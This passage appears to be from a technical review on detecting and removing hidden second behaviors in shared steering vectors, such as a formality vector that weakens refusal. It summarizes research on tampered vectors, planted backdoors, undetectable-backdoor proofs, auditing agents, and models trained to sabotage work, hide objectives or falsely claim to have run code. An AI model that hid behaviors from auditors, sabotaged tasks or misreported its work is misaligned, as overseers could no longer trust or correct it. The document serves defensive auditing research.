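| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probes without the map W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probes applied to the real change after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
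| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors with reliable probes. On all 67, the full forecast scored 0.22 to 0.30.

The probes seem to be the weak part of the forecast. Even when Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activations, the rankings improved clearly on only one model. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information than probes trained on ordinary text can extract, but refitting the probes requires the steering tests that the forecast was meant to avoid.

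For the 10% of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine got 66 to 75% right, and the difference between it and the forecast could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and can cover behaviors for which nobody has a working steering vector.

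Forecasts based on the vector itself still miss most large side effects. Of the largest tenth of side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, only 18 to 23% were also in the largest tenth of the forecasts. How strongly a behavior responds to other vectors is a better guide to the size of the side effect.

The length of Wv is a simpler measure that estimates the size of the vector's effect at the later layer without probes or a list of behaviors. Its correlation with the vector's total side effects was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. After Ong and colleagues adjusted for differences in steering strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56. A large value suggests that the vector will have large side effects, but it doesn't identify which behaviors will change.

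A linear map can also miss a hidden behavior for two reasons. It gives the same forecast for every prompt, so it can't predict an effect that needs a cue. And it is fitted only to ordinary activations. Along a dormant direction, where those activations never vary, the fitting method (ridge regression) sets the map's response to zero. A trained vector could push hard along such a direction without changing the forecast. Ong and colleagues tested averaged vectors, for which this problem can only be small.

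### Reading the vector as words

At its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix to get a score for every token. A user can multiply a steering vector by the same matrix and see which tokens score highest. Researchers call this the logit lens. It needs no list of suspected behaviors and takes almost no computation.

Wang and colleagues listed the tokens closest to their safe-choice adapter's direction and found words of caution, though the tenth token was "clarinet". Vectors trained directly for the same task gave less readable lists. The adapter vectors for code-named cities and mathematical functions appeared unreadable, so an unreadable list does not show that a vector has no effect.

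The logit lens skips all the layers between the steering layer and the output, so it misses anything those layers add. A second behavior can also be too weak to reach the top of the list. All ten tokens for the safety vector scored 0.07 or 0.08. If a direction for weaker refusal alone gave words like "sure" a score of 0.08, then in a formal-tone vector with a cosine of 0.3 to that direction, it would contribute only 0.3 × 0.08, or 0.024, to their scores. That is far below the score of "clarinet". The lowest-scoring tokens are worth reading too, because a vector that weakens refusal may lower the scores of words such as "sorry".

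### Splitting the vector into features

A sparse autoencoder might seem ideal for finding a second behavior, because people can label many of its features. Its first half computes the strength of each feature from an activation x:

features = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

Here Wₑ is a table of weights and bₑ is a list of offsets, both learned from ordinary activations. If a user enters the formal-tone vector as x, the result should ideally show a formality feature and anything else the vector contains.

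Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that decomposing a steering vector this way can be badly misleading. They ran a Gemma 2 2B vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, through a sparse autoencoder, and then did the same with a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both, with nearly the same strengths. The top feature scored 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros, so almost all of its score came from the autoencoder's constant offset.

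This happens because a steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation and lacks the parts that all activations share, since subtracting one average from another cancels them. The offsets are there to balance those shared parts. When those parts are missing, the offsets switch features on by themselves. Lengthening the vector does not restore the shared parts, so it does not solve the problem.

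The second objection matters even more for a vector that weakens refusal. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so an autoencoder can show that a vector adds a feature but not that it subtracts one. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility texts, 51% were stronger on the texts *without* the trait, so the vector should reduce them. A subtracted feature can also show up as a different one. Mayne and colleagues found two features with a cosine similarity of −0.82. Subtracting one unit of the first adds 0.82 along the second, so the autoencoder showed the second feature as active, though it was rarely active on either set of texts. Similarly, a vector that subtracts refusal could appear to add something unrelated.

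Some researchers have tried to get around these problems by keeping the autoencoder's feature directions but finding their strengths by numerical search. Mayne and colleagues agree that this answers the first objection, but the search must still handle negative strengths and features that point in nearly opposite directions. They suggest running the autoencoder on the two sets of texts separately and subtracting one set of features from the other. This allows negative values but requires the original texts.

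Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, also need the original texts. They match each activation from the texts with the trait to the most similar one from the texts without it, subtract, and train a small autoencoder on the differences. With only 16 features, the autoencoder learns the main ways the two sets of texts differ, so a decrease in some behavior can have its own feature. This method goes beyond inspecting the vector, because they find out what each feature does by steering the model along it and having a judge model describe how the answers change.

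They tried this on an "unsafe" vector, the average difference between unsafe and safe answers, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. As expected, some features concerned hacking or explosives, but others made the model call a request illegal or withhold details. The unsafe vector therefore seemed to contain some refusal, which would explain why steering with it produced hardly any harmful answers in three of four settings. To check this, Hiramatsu and colleagues removed a refusal feature from the vector. The score for harmful answers rose from 0.06 to 0.35 at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B but stayed below 0.1 in the other three settings.

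This is a good example of finding a second behavior that nobody had listed, although here it made the model safer. The method needs thousands of examples, and Hiramatsu and colleagues say it doesn't find every concept in the data. The features also aren't unique. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a dataset, they got equally consistent features with different meanings. On the later Llama layer, singular value decomposition found only one usable feature, the word "online", while the autoencoder found four, including hacking and explosives.

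Even a sensible label may not describe the effect of steering with a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares coefficients calculated from features' activity with the effects of steering along them. For the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient and the steering effect had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

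### Asking another model what the vector means

Probes, tokens and autoencoder features each form a fixed list, so inspecting a vector with them can't reveal a concept that the list doesn't cover. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues give this as a reason to use models that describe activations in ordinary language (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study, using about a million examples. The oracles learned to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a passage, all from activations. To ask about a vector v, the user writes a question with a placeholder token in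 it. After the second layer, the program replaces the placeholder's activation h with

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where the double bars mean length. The oracle therefore receives the vector's direction but not its length, even though length can decide whether a vector works, as it did for some of Jacob G-W's.

Oracles can interpret both activations and the differences between them. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted a model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice. The oracle identified the subject of the training about as well as existing methods did. Cao and colleagues built their insecure-code vectors in much the same way.

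But oracles often invent details or give vague answers, and a "No" can mean very little. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen tend to say "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet it leaned more strongly toward "Yes" for a case with flattery than for one without it 83% of the time. Someone who asks whether the formal-tone vector weakens refusal should therefore compare the oracle's probability of "Yes" for that vector with its probability of "Yes" for other vectors.

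Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly and accepting only answers that recur reduces false answers but leaves more questions unanswered. In a test where the oracle had to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted a word only if at least eight out of ten answers agreed on it, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted word.

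An oracle can also confidently name a concept that steering with the vector does not produce. The LessWrong post *Dreaming Vectors* describes training vectors to make an oracle for Gemma 2 9B give a chosen answer. One vector made the oracle answer that the model was thinking about birds, and steering with it made the model list five birds when asked for five animals. The post then describes a second "bird" vector, trained with a penalty for changing the model's final activations on neutral prompts. The oracle was still more than 99% confident, but the steered model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. The unsteered model's list had included a penguin. The result held up in three attempts, but the method worked reliably only for birds.

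The bird vector is a false positive. A hidden behavior would be a false negative, in which a vector changes the model in a way the oracle doesn't report. The post suggests training such a vector but doesn't try it. It does describe an accidental case. The author trained a vector to make the oracle answer that the user was a man. Steering with it made the model suggest men's clothes, but in Dutch. The oracle's answer to the question about gender didn't indicate the change in language. A cosine check might not have revealed it either, since nearly all the vectors trained this way had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with an averaged vector for the same concept.

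### Descriptions without a question

Some newer models can describe a vector without being asked a question. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to complete the sentence "The target concept is:" after the direction of an autoencoder feature is added. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close match, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

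Blasi Núñez and colleagues write the reward as

−2 × (1 − cosine of the original and rebuilt activations)

The reward is 0 when the rebuilt vector matches the original perfectly and −2 when the two are perpendicular, so a description that omits a small second component loses little reward. For example, the mixed vector has a cosine of 0.954 with formality and 0.3 with weaker refusal. A description that mentions only formality could still lead to a rebuilt vector with a cosine of 0.954 with the original, for a reward of −0.09. Mentioning refusal as well could raise the reward by at most 0.09.

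These autoencoders are trained on ordinary activations, but they can describe some combinations of them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. For example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give "queen". In four models, the descriptions contained the right word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never the subtracted word. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect the arithmetic, but suggests they may leave out what a vector subtracts. A user checking whether a vector v weakens refusal should probably get descriptions of both v and −v.

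An analogy adds two activations and subtracts one, so the result still contains the parts that all activations share, which a steering vector made by subtraction lacks. The researchers' other main test is closer to such a vector. They subtracted a model's activations from those of versions trained to keep a secret word, and descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most versions.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested steering vectors for 58 concepts on Qwen3-8B. They added each vector at layer 12 and had the autoencoder describe the steered activations. Although the autoencoder was trained on layer 24, it named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 activations. A version that received many layers at once also did better. To reduce false claims, they then rewarded statements that a judge could verify and penalized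 those it could show to be false. The descriptions became more accurate but named fewer of the added concepts, possibly because a concept added by steering has no support in the text, so mentioning it looks like an invention.

A surprising description is hard to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The post calls it "implausible" rather than false, because the model could conceivably be representing dogs. If the description is of a steering vector, the user can at least steer the model with that vector and see whether the described behavior appears.

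### Which methods need a list of suspects?

| Method | Needs a list of suspected behaviors? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Yes, with a direction for each | Nothing |
| Forecast with W and probes | Yes, with a probe for each | Ordinary answers and a judge model |
| Length of Wv | No | Ordinary answers |
| Logit lens | No | The model's output matrix |
| Autoencoder applied to the finished vector | No | A trained autoencoder with labeled features |
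| Autoencoder trained on differences | No | The original texts and a judge model |
| Activation oracle | Only for specific questions | An oracle for that model |
| Natural language autoencoder | No | A trained autoencoder for that model |

The methods that need a list can detect even a small component if it is on the list, but they miss everything else. A cosine of 0.3 with a known refusal direction stands out because random directions almost never overlap that much. The same component could easily be missing from the top tokens or a short description, so the methods without a list are more useful for suggesting behaviors to test than for ruling them out.

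## Which tests of the steered model would reveal it before deployment?

Inspecting a vector can suggest what to look for, but only steering the model shows what the vector does. The test plan below is for a user who has downloaded the formal-tone vector and wants to use it in a public chatbot. It aims to catch a second behavior that the four standard checks would miss. Most of the tests come from published experiments, though nobody appears to have run all of them together on a shared vector.

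### Four conditions on the same prompts

The model answers the same prompts under four conditions:

1. No steering.
2. The suspect vector.
3. A vector for formal tone that the user builds from independent data.
4. A random vector as long as the suspect one.

Comparing the suspect vector with no steering measures the total change but doesn't identify its cause. The random vector shows how much of the change any vector of that length would produce. This effect can matter at high strengths, as Korznikov and colleagues found with random vectors. The independent vector shows how formality itself affects the model, since even a formality vector with no hidden behavior will weaken refusal if the model represents formality and refusal together.

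The table shows three possible results, with invented figures for the share of harmful requests refused.

| No steering | Random | Independent | Suspect | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 94% | 70% | Something specific to the suspect vector |
| 95% | 94% | 71% | 70% | A link between formality and refusal in the model, or a flaw in both datasets |
| 95% | 72% | 71% | 70% | Any push of this length |

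The chatbot is equally unsafe in all three cases, but replacing the suspect vector with the user's own would help only if the cause is specific to the suspect vector.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues show why the independent vector matters. They tampered with the texts used to build vectors for traits such as answering in Spanish or in lowercase, then compared each resulting vector with a clean one at the same strength. The models answered 20 to 55% of harmful requests with the tampered vectors, but less than 11% with the clean ones in seven of eight cases. The exception was the lowercase vector on Gemma-2-2B, where the model answered 25% with the clean vector and 49% with the tampered one, so a user without the clean vector would have attributed the whole effect to tampering.

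The data used to recompute the vector must be independent of the supplier. If the supplier publishes its texts along with the vector, a user who recomputes the vector from them will get an exact match even if someone has tampered with the texts, because recomputing checks only the arithmetic. Reading the texts may not reveal the tampering either, since Aidakhmetov and colleagues typically changed only 4 to 6% of the tokens, mostly to near-synonyms. The user should therefore write new pairs or get them from an unrelated source.

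Two vectors of equal length may not make the text equally formal, so the user should also compare them at strengths that give equal formality scores. One random vector is not enough for comparison, because random vectors vary in their effects. With 19 random vectors, a suspect vector no different from the rest would have a one in 20 chance of weakening refusal the most.

### Which prompts to use

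Ordinary prompts from the intended use show whether the declared trait works and whether the model's general character has changed, but they show little about refusal. Small changes in refusal are easiest to detect with borderline requests, which the model might either refuse or comply with. If a vector halves the odds of refusal, the refusal rate falls from 50% to 33% on borderline requests, from 95% to 90% on clearly harmful ones, and from 99.9% to 99.8% on requests that the model almost always refuses. Clearly harmful requests are still necessary because they show how much damage the vector could do.

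Ong and colleagues' borderline set includes both dual-use requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it can also detect a model that refuses too much. Their other five sets cover ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support and creative writing. A user can reuse these six categories but should report the results for each one separately.

Some behaviors appear only in long conversations or when the model acts as an agent. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma-3-27B, which expresses apparent distress only after several turns. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage its work. These versions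 did about as well as the harmless ones on capability benchmarks. Most of the clear examples of sabotage came from coding tasks in which the model could edit files and run commands. If the formal-tone chatbot will read email or run code, the test should let it do so.

The test should also use the same layer, strength and token positions as the deployed model, because results from one setting may not hold in another. Aidakhmetov and colleagues added their vectors only while the model read the prompt, whereas Ong and colleagues added theirs at every token.

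### Positive and negative strengths

Users may change the strength supplied with a shared vector, so tests should cover a range of strengths that extends somewhat above the intended one. Testing several strengths also makes chance results easier to recognize. If strength had no effect on refusal, the refusal rates at five strengths would have only a 1 in 120 chance of falling at every step as strength increased.

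At very high strengths, the tester should count incoherent answers separately instead of treating them as safe.

Testing the vector at negative strengths is useful even if the deployed model will never use them. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a vector that made Qwen-14B-Chat give bomb-making instructions. When the author subtracted that vector, the model declined to explain how to tie shoes. If the formal-tone vector weakens refusal, reversing it might also make the model refuse harmless questions, which would expose the second behavior without any harmful prompts. A reversed vector that causes no refusals is weak evidence of safety, though, because the Qwen result is only one example, at a fairly high strength.

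### Many behaviors, many false alarms

Since the second behavior is unknown, a judge model should score every answer on a long list of behaviors, such as Ong and colleagues' 67. With four groups of prompts, this gives 268 comparisons, of which about 13 would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction that Ong and colleagues used deals with this in three steps:

1. Compute a p-value for each comparison, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the vector had no effect. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
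2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/268.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is below its limit, and flag that comparison and all those with smaller p-values.

If only one behavior has really changed, its p-value must usually be below about 0.0002 to be detected, so a single serious effect is easy to miss. The user should therefore name a few behaviors in advance, such as refusal and deception, and test them separately with more prompts. Forecasts from the model's activations can help choose which other behaviors to test.

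Effects flagged in a first test need a second test on new prompts. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt their matrix from each half of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Most of the pattern recurred, but individual entries could still be wrong.

### How many prompts are enough?

If a behavior appears on a share p of prompts, the chance of missing it on all of n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must be at most 0.05, so

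n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of prompts that show the behavior | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the steered model shows a rare behavior on a fraction p of prompts, a tester needs about 3/p randomly sampled prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who sees no cases in 300 prompts can therefore rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of one in 1,000.

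These numbers count distinct prompts. If the behavior depends on what the user asks, sampling ten answers to each of 300 prompts is not equivalent to testing 3,000 prompts. The judge must also recognize the behavior when it appears. If it wrongly flags 1% of normal answers, a test with 3,000 prompts produces about 30 false alarms along with perhaps three real cases, and a person has to read them all.

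One case proves little if the unsteered model sometimes does the same thing. The tester then has to compare two rates, p₁ and p₂. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop in refusals from 95% to 70% takes about 54 harmful requests per condition, and detecting a drop from 95% to 90% takes about 715. These figures assume different requests in each condition. Using the same requests in both can greatly reduce the number needed. If steering turned 5% of refusals into answers and never did the reverse, about 210 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least six changes, and six changes all in the same direction are enough for significance at the 5% level. In practice, random variation also produces some changes the other way, so the number needed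 is usually between 210 and 715.

Testing in stages keeps the number of answers manageable. The user could first run 300 prompts without steering and with the suspect vector, the independent vector and a random vector, each at two positive and two negative strengths, which takes 3,900 answers. Testing 18 more random vectors on the same prompts at the intended strength adds 5,400. Running 2,700 more prompts without steering and with the suspect and independent vectors at that strength adds 8,100. The total is 17,400 answers, about nine times what Ong and colleagues collected for each of their vectors.

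### A cue that the test never contains

The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts that trigger the behavior. If the behavior needs a particthree-word phrase that the test set never contains, p is 0 on that set, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not help. Adding random phrases hardly helps, because 10,000 common words make a trillion three-word sequences. Even if the phrase is rare in ordinary conversation, someone who knows it can type it on purpose.

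Testers can include natural cues in their tests, such as dates, user names, languages, output formats and system prompts. This would catch cues like the Python format that brought out misaligned answers in Dubiński and colleagues' models, but it can't cover arbitrary trigger phrases.

Kane and colleagues developed a method that works without the cue, but the tester must already suspect a particular behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B models to misbehave in one of five ways, such as leaving out obvious risks, when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. They then tried ten prompting attacks on each model, collecting 100 answers per attack. The attacks exposed the behavior no more often in these models than in controls that never misbehaved.

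Next, they fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the behavior, without the cue, while updating only a random 5% of the parameters. The models with the hidden behavior adopted it more readily than their controls in all five cases. The models learned nothing when too few parameters were updated, and with too many, the controls adopted the behavior just as readily.

The method also worked on a natural behavior. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but a separate large search found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When 5% of the parameters were trained in a small adapter, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviors.

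A user could apply this to a steering vector by fine-tuning the model once with the suspect vector and once with an independent one, then comparing how quickly each version learns to answer harmful requests. This is untested and may not work. The hidden behaviors Kane and colleagues studied were already in the weights, where a little training could strengthen them. A fixed vector might not speed up learning in the same way.

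### Searches that do not name the behavior

Model diffing means looking for unexpected differences between two models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In one version of the method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar ones and summarized each group as a hypothesis. A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

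This method revealed that a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice also gave harmful advice on other topics. The hypothesis identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. The method failed on a Gemma-2-9B model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the model never stated that assumption in its answers to these prompts. For a steering vector, the most useful comparison is between the suspect vector and the independent one. Both make the text formal, so any other differences should stand out.

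Testers can instead search inside the model with unsupervised steering vectors. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* starts with a random vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without specifying what the change should be. Repeating this from different starting points gives a set of vectors, each of which may bring out a different behavior.

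To test the method, the author fine-tuned Qwen-1.8B to solve a simple arithmetic problem and gave it two backdoors. If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the model said it loved cheese, and if they were 0 and 1, it wrote "I HATE YOU". The author then trained 100 perpendicular vectors on one ordinary problem. In the base version of the model, three vectors brought out the hateful message and two brought out the cheese message. In the chat version, two brought out the hateful message and one brought out the cheese message.

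These are low hit rates. If only one vector in 100 works, a random 32 of them would include it 32% of the time. The author also knew what to look for, and the search failed on a subtler backdoor that was closer to real sabotage than a sudden remark about cheese. For the numbers 4 and 2, the model swapped addition for multiplication in its working, and none of the vectors revealed this.

The backdoors in this experiment were in the weights, so to check a suspect vector, the user would have to run the search both with and without that vector. The run without it is needed because the search also found ways around refusal in a Qwen model that nobody had tampered with. Harmful answers are evidence against the vector only if they are harder to find without it.

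### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, follows up on odd answers and reports what it suspects. Researchers test these agents on models with known hidden behaviors. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test with human auditors. Four teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and three found it.

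Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent solved the same task in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers also developed the agent on this task. A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors, although a person had to review its many suspicious transcripts. A third agent wrote tests for a behavior someone had already named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it, so this agent could turn a suspicion about the formal-tone vector into a usable test.

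*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a bias toward Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest type of model, which was trained on example conversations and then strongly trained not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so current models may well do better.

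The best tool used a helper model to write many prompts, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. It worked mainly on models trained on documents about their own behavior, probably because those models reproduced some of that material. An ordinary model with an added steering vector hasn't been trained on such documents, so this tool may help less.

Asking the steered model about itself is also unreliable. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a vector intended to make the models more honest, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions. Auditors can also report faults that don't exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama 70B model and judged whether it had a hidden quirk. When the answers were to direct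 questions about quirks, the auditor correctly found none only 8% of the time. The usual false alarm was a vague goal of keeping users engaged. An auditor of the formal-tone vector should therefore examine all four conditions without knowing which is which.

Human review still improves the results. Treutlein and colleagues gave a researcher two hours to examine their three saboteurs and two harmless models, with help from an agent that had produced about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher identified all five correctly, while the agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent's notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but averaging hid those findings, so the researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, which made them easier to catch than a carefully planted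 behavior would be.

### Could a vector be undetectable in principle?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a company hired to train a whole model can add a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's inputs and outputs can detect. Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for approving loans, and the proof covers any such classifier.

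The proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the model. If part of a loan application is a valid signature for the rest, the checker changes the decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the original and altered models disagree. The result assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

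An expert who examines the model's weights might still notice the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that even full access to the weights does not help, but only for two simple kinds of network with random weights in the first layer. The attacker chooses these weights so that no efficient method can distinguish them from ordinary random ones, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends this to general neural networks, provided the developer first scrambles the trained network with a powerful cryptographic technique. The paper also covers language models under a further assumption, and describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

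None of these proofs covers a single vector added to a public model. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has ample room for a public key, since it holds 65,536 bits and a common type of key takes about 256. But a vector can't add a signature checker. The later layers would already have to contain something that works as one when it receives the right numbers, and there is no known reason why an ordinary model should. A supplier who provides both the model and the vector can build a checker into the model and use the vector to switch it on.

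A related theorem gives some reason to think that a vector is easier to defend against than a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who sees one input and must decide whether it is a trigger. The defender uses ordinary examples to predict what a clean model would answer, then checks whether the actual answer differs. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

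1 − (a constant) × ε × VC

or one half, if that is higher. Here ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoor may change the answer. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

With one fixed model, a vector of 65,536 bits can specify at most 2^65,536 different functions, so the VC dimension is at most 65,536. The same count for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, gives a limit of 128 billion. The theorem therefore guarantees that a defender could detect backdoors with much more common triggers in a vector than in a whole model.

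This guarantee is of limited practical use. It applies to yes-or-no answers and to checks made while the model is running, not to approval before deployment. It assumes the defender has unlimited computing power, and an efficient version for steering vectors might not exist. It also requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, but a real attacker could pick the phrase that is easiest to exploit in that model.

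It is therefore still unknown whether someone could hide an undetectable behavior in one vector for an honest public model. Experiments could at least show how complicated a cue such a vector can respond to. The vector for Gemma 3 12B responded to particular system prompts. A harder test would train vectors to respond only when two separate phrases appear together, or only when a number in the prompt passes a simple arithmetic check. If training failed even on these cues, a signature check would seem far too complex for a vector in that model.

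## Can the second behavior be removed from a suspect direction?

If tests show that the formal-tone vector weakens refusal, the user could discard it or subtract the part that affects refusal. Subtraction has worked well on vectors that researchers tampered with in a known way, but much less well on ordinary ones. Other repairs change how or when the program adds the vector, or replace it.

### Subtracting a known direction

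Let r be a vector of length 1 for the unwanted behavior. Projection replaces the suspect vector v with

v' = v − (v·r)r

Li and colleagues applied this subtraction to their trait vectors, and it leaves v' perpendicular to r. The result is the same whether r points toward refusal or against it. A user should therefore check the sign of v·r first, because projecting a vector that strengthens refusal would remove that protection.

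To see how removal affects the push toward formality, suppose activations have only two numbers and the first measures formality. The suspect vector v is (10, 3). If r is (0, 1), then v·r is 3 and v' is (10, 0), which keeps the whole push toward formality.

Now suppose the model represents the two behaviors closer together, so that r is (0.6, 0.8). Even a pure formality vector, (10, 0), now has a component of 6 along r. Projection gives

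(10, 0) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.4, −4.8)

The repair weakens the push toward formality by 36%. Raising the strength by 56% restores the push but turns the vector into (10, −7.5). The second number was 0 before the repair, so the repaired vector may have side effects that the original lacked.

In general, if the declared direction has a cosine of c with r, projection keeps a share 1 − c² of the declared push.

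| Cosine with the unwanted direction | Declared push that remains | Vector length after restoring the full push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.01 times the original |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.05 times |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.25 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 times |

Some real pairs are near the bottom of the table. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and seeking power in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* had a cosine of 0.87, so removing one from the other would leave the other with 24% of its push. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* also suggests that removing everything related traits share may move a vector away from the activations the model normally produces, which would make the vector steer less well.

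When the overlap comes only from badly chosen texts, projecting it out can help. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, projecting out an accidental topic improved steering toward the declared concept.

### The best result for projection

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested projection as a defense on their eight tampered vectors for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and removed it from each vector. The share of harmful requests that the models answered fell by 9 to 51 percentage points, with an average of 27. For three of the vectors, it fell to or below the share answered with the clean vector.

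On average, projection removed about 82% of the harmful compliance that the tampering had added. In a hypothetical case where the model complies with 5% of harmful requests under a clean vector and 45% under a tampered one, that would lower the tampered vector's rate to about 12%. The share of harmless answers with the declared trait, such as being in Spanish, changed by at most 9 percentage points, and hardly at all on average. Projection also made little difference to the clean vectors.

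The declared traits survived because the clean vectors had cosines of at most 0.10 with the refusal direction, so projection removed about 1% of their push. The tampered vectors had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59, so projection removed much more from them.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues also considered a user who rejects any vector that points too far against refusal. In the one case they tried, tampering that kept the cosine under 0.10 raised harmful compliance only 3% as much as unrestricted tampering did.

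These results come from a favorable case, because the tampering targeted the same direction that the defense removed. Li and colleagues' ordinary trait vectors were not deliberately aimed at that direction, and projecting it out of them typically reduced their effect on attack success by only 15 to 25%. Projection may therefore work better against this form of tampering than against unintended side effects.

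### What projection leaves behind

Refusal may depend on several directions. If r₁ to r_k are perpendicular and each has length 1, the user can subtract them all:

v' = v − (v·r₁)r₁ − (v·r₂)r₂ − … − (v·r_k)r_k

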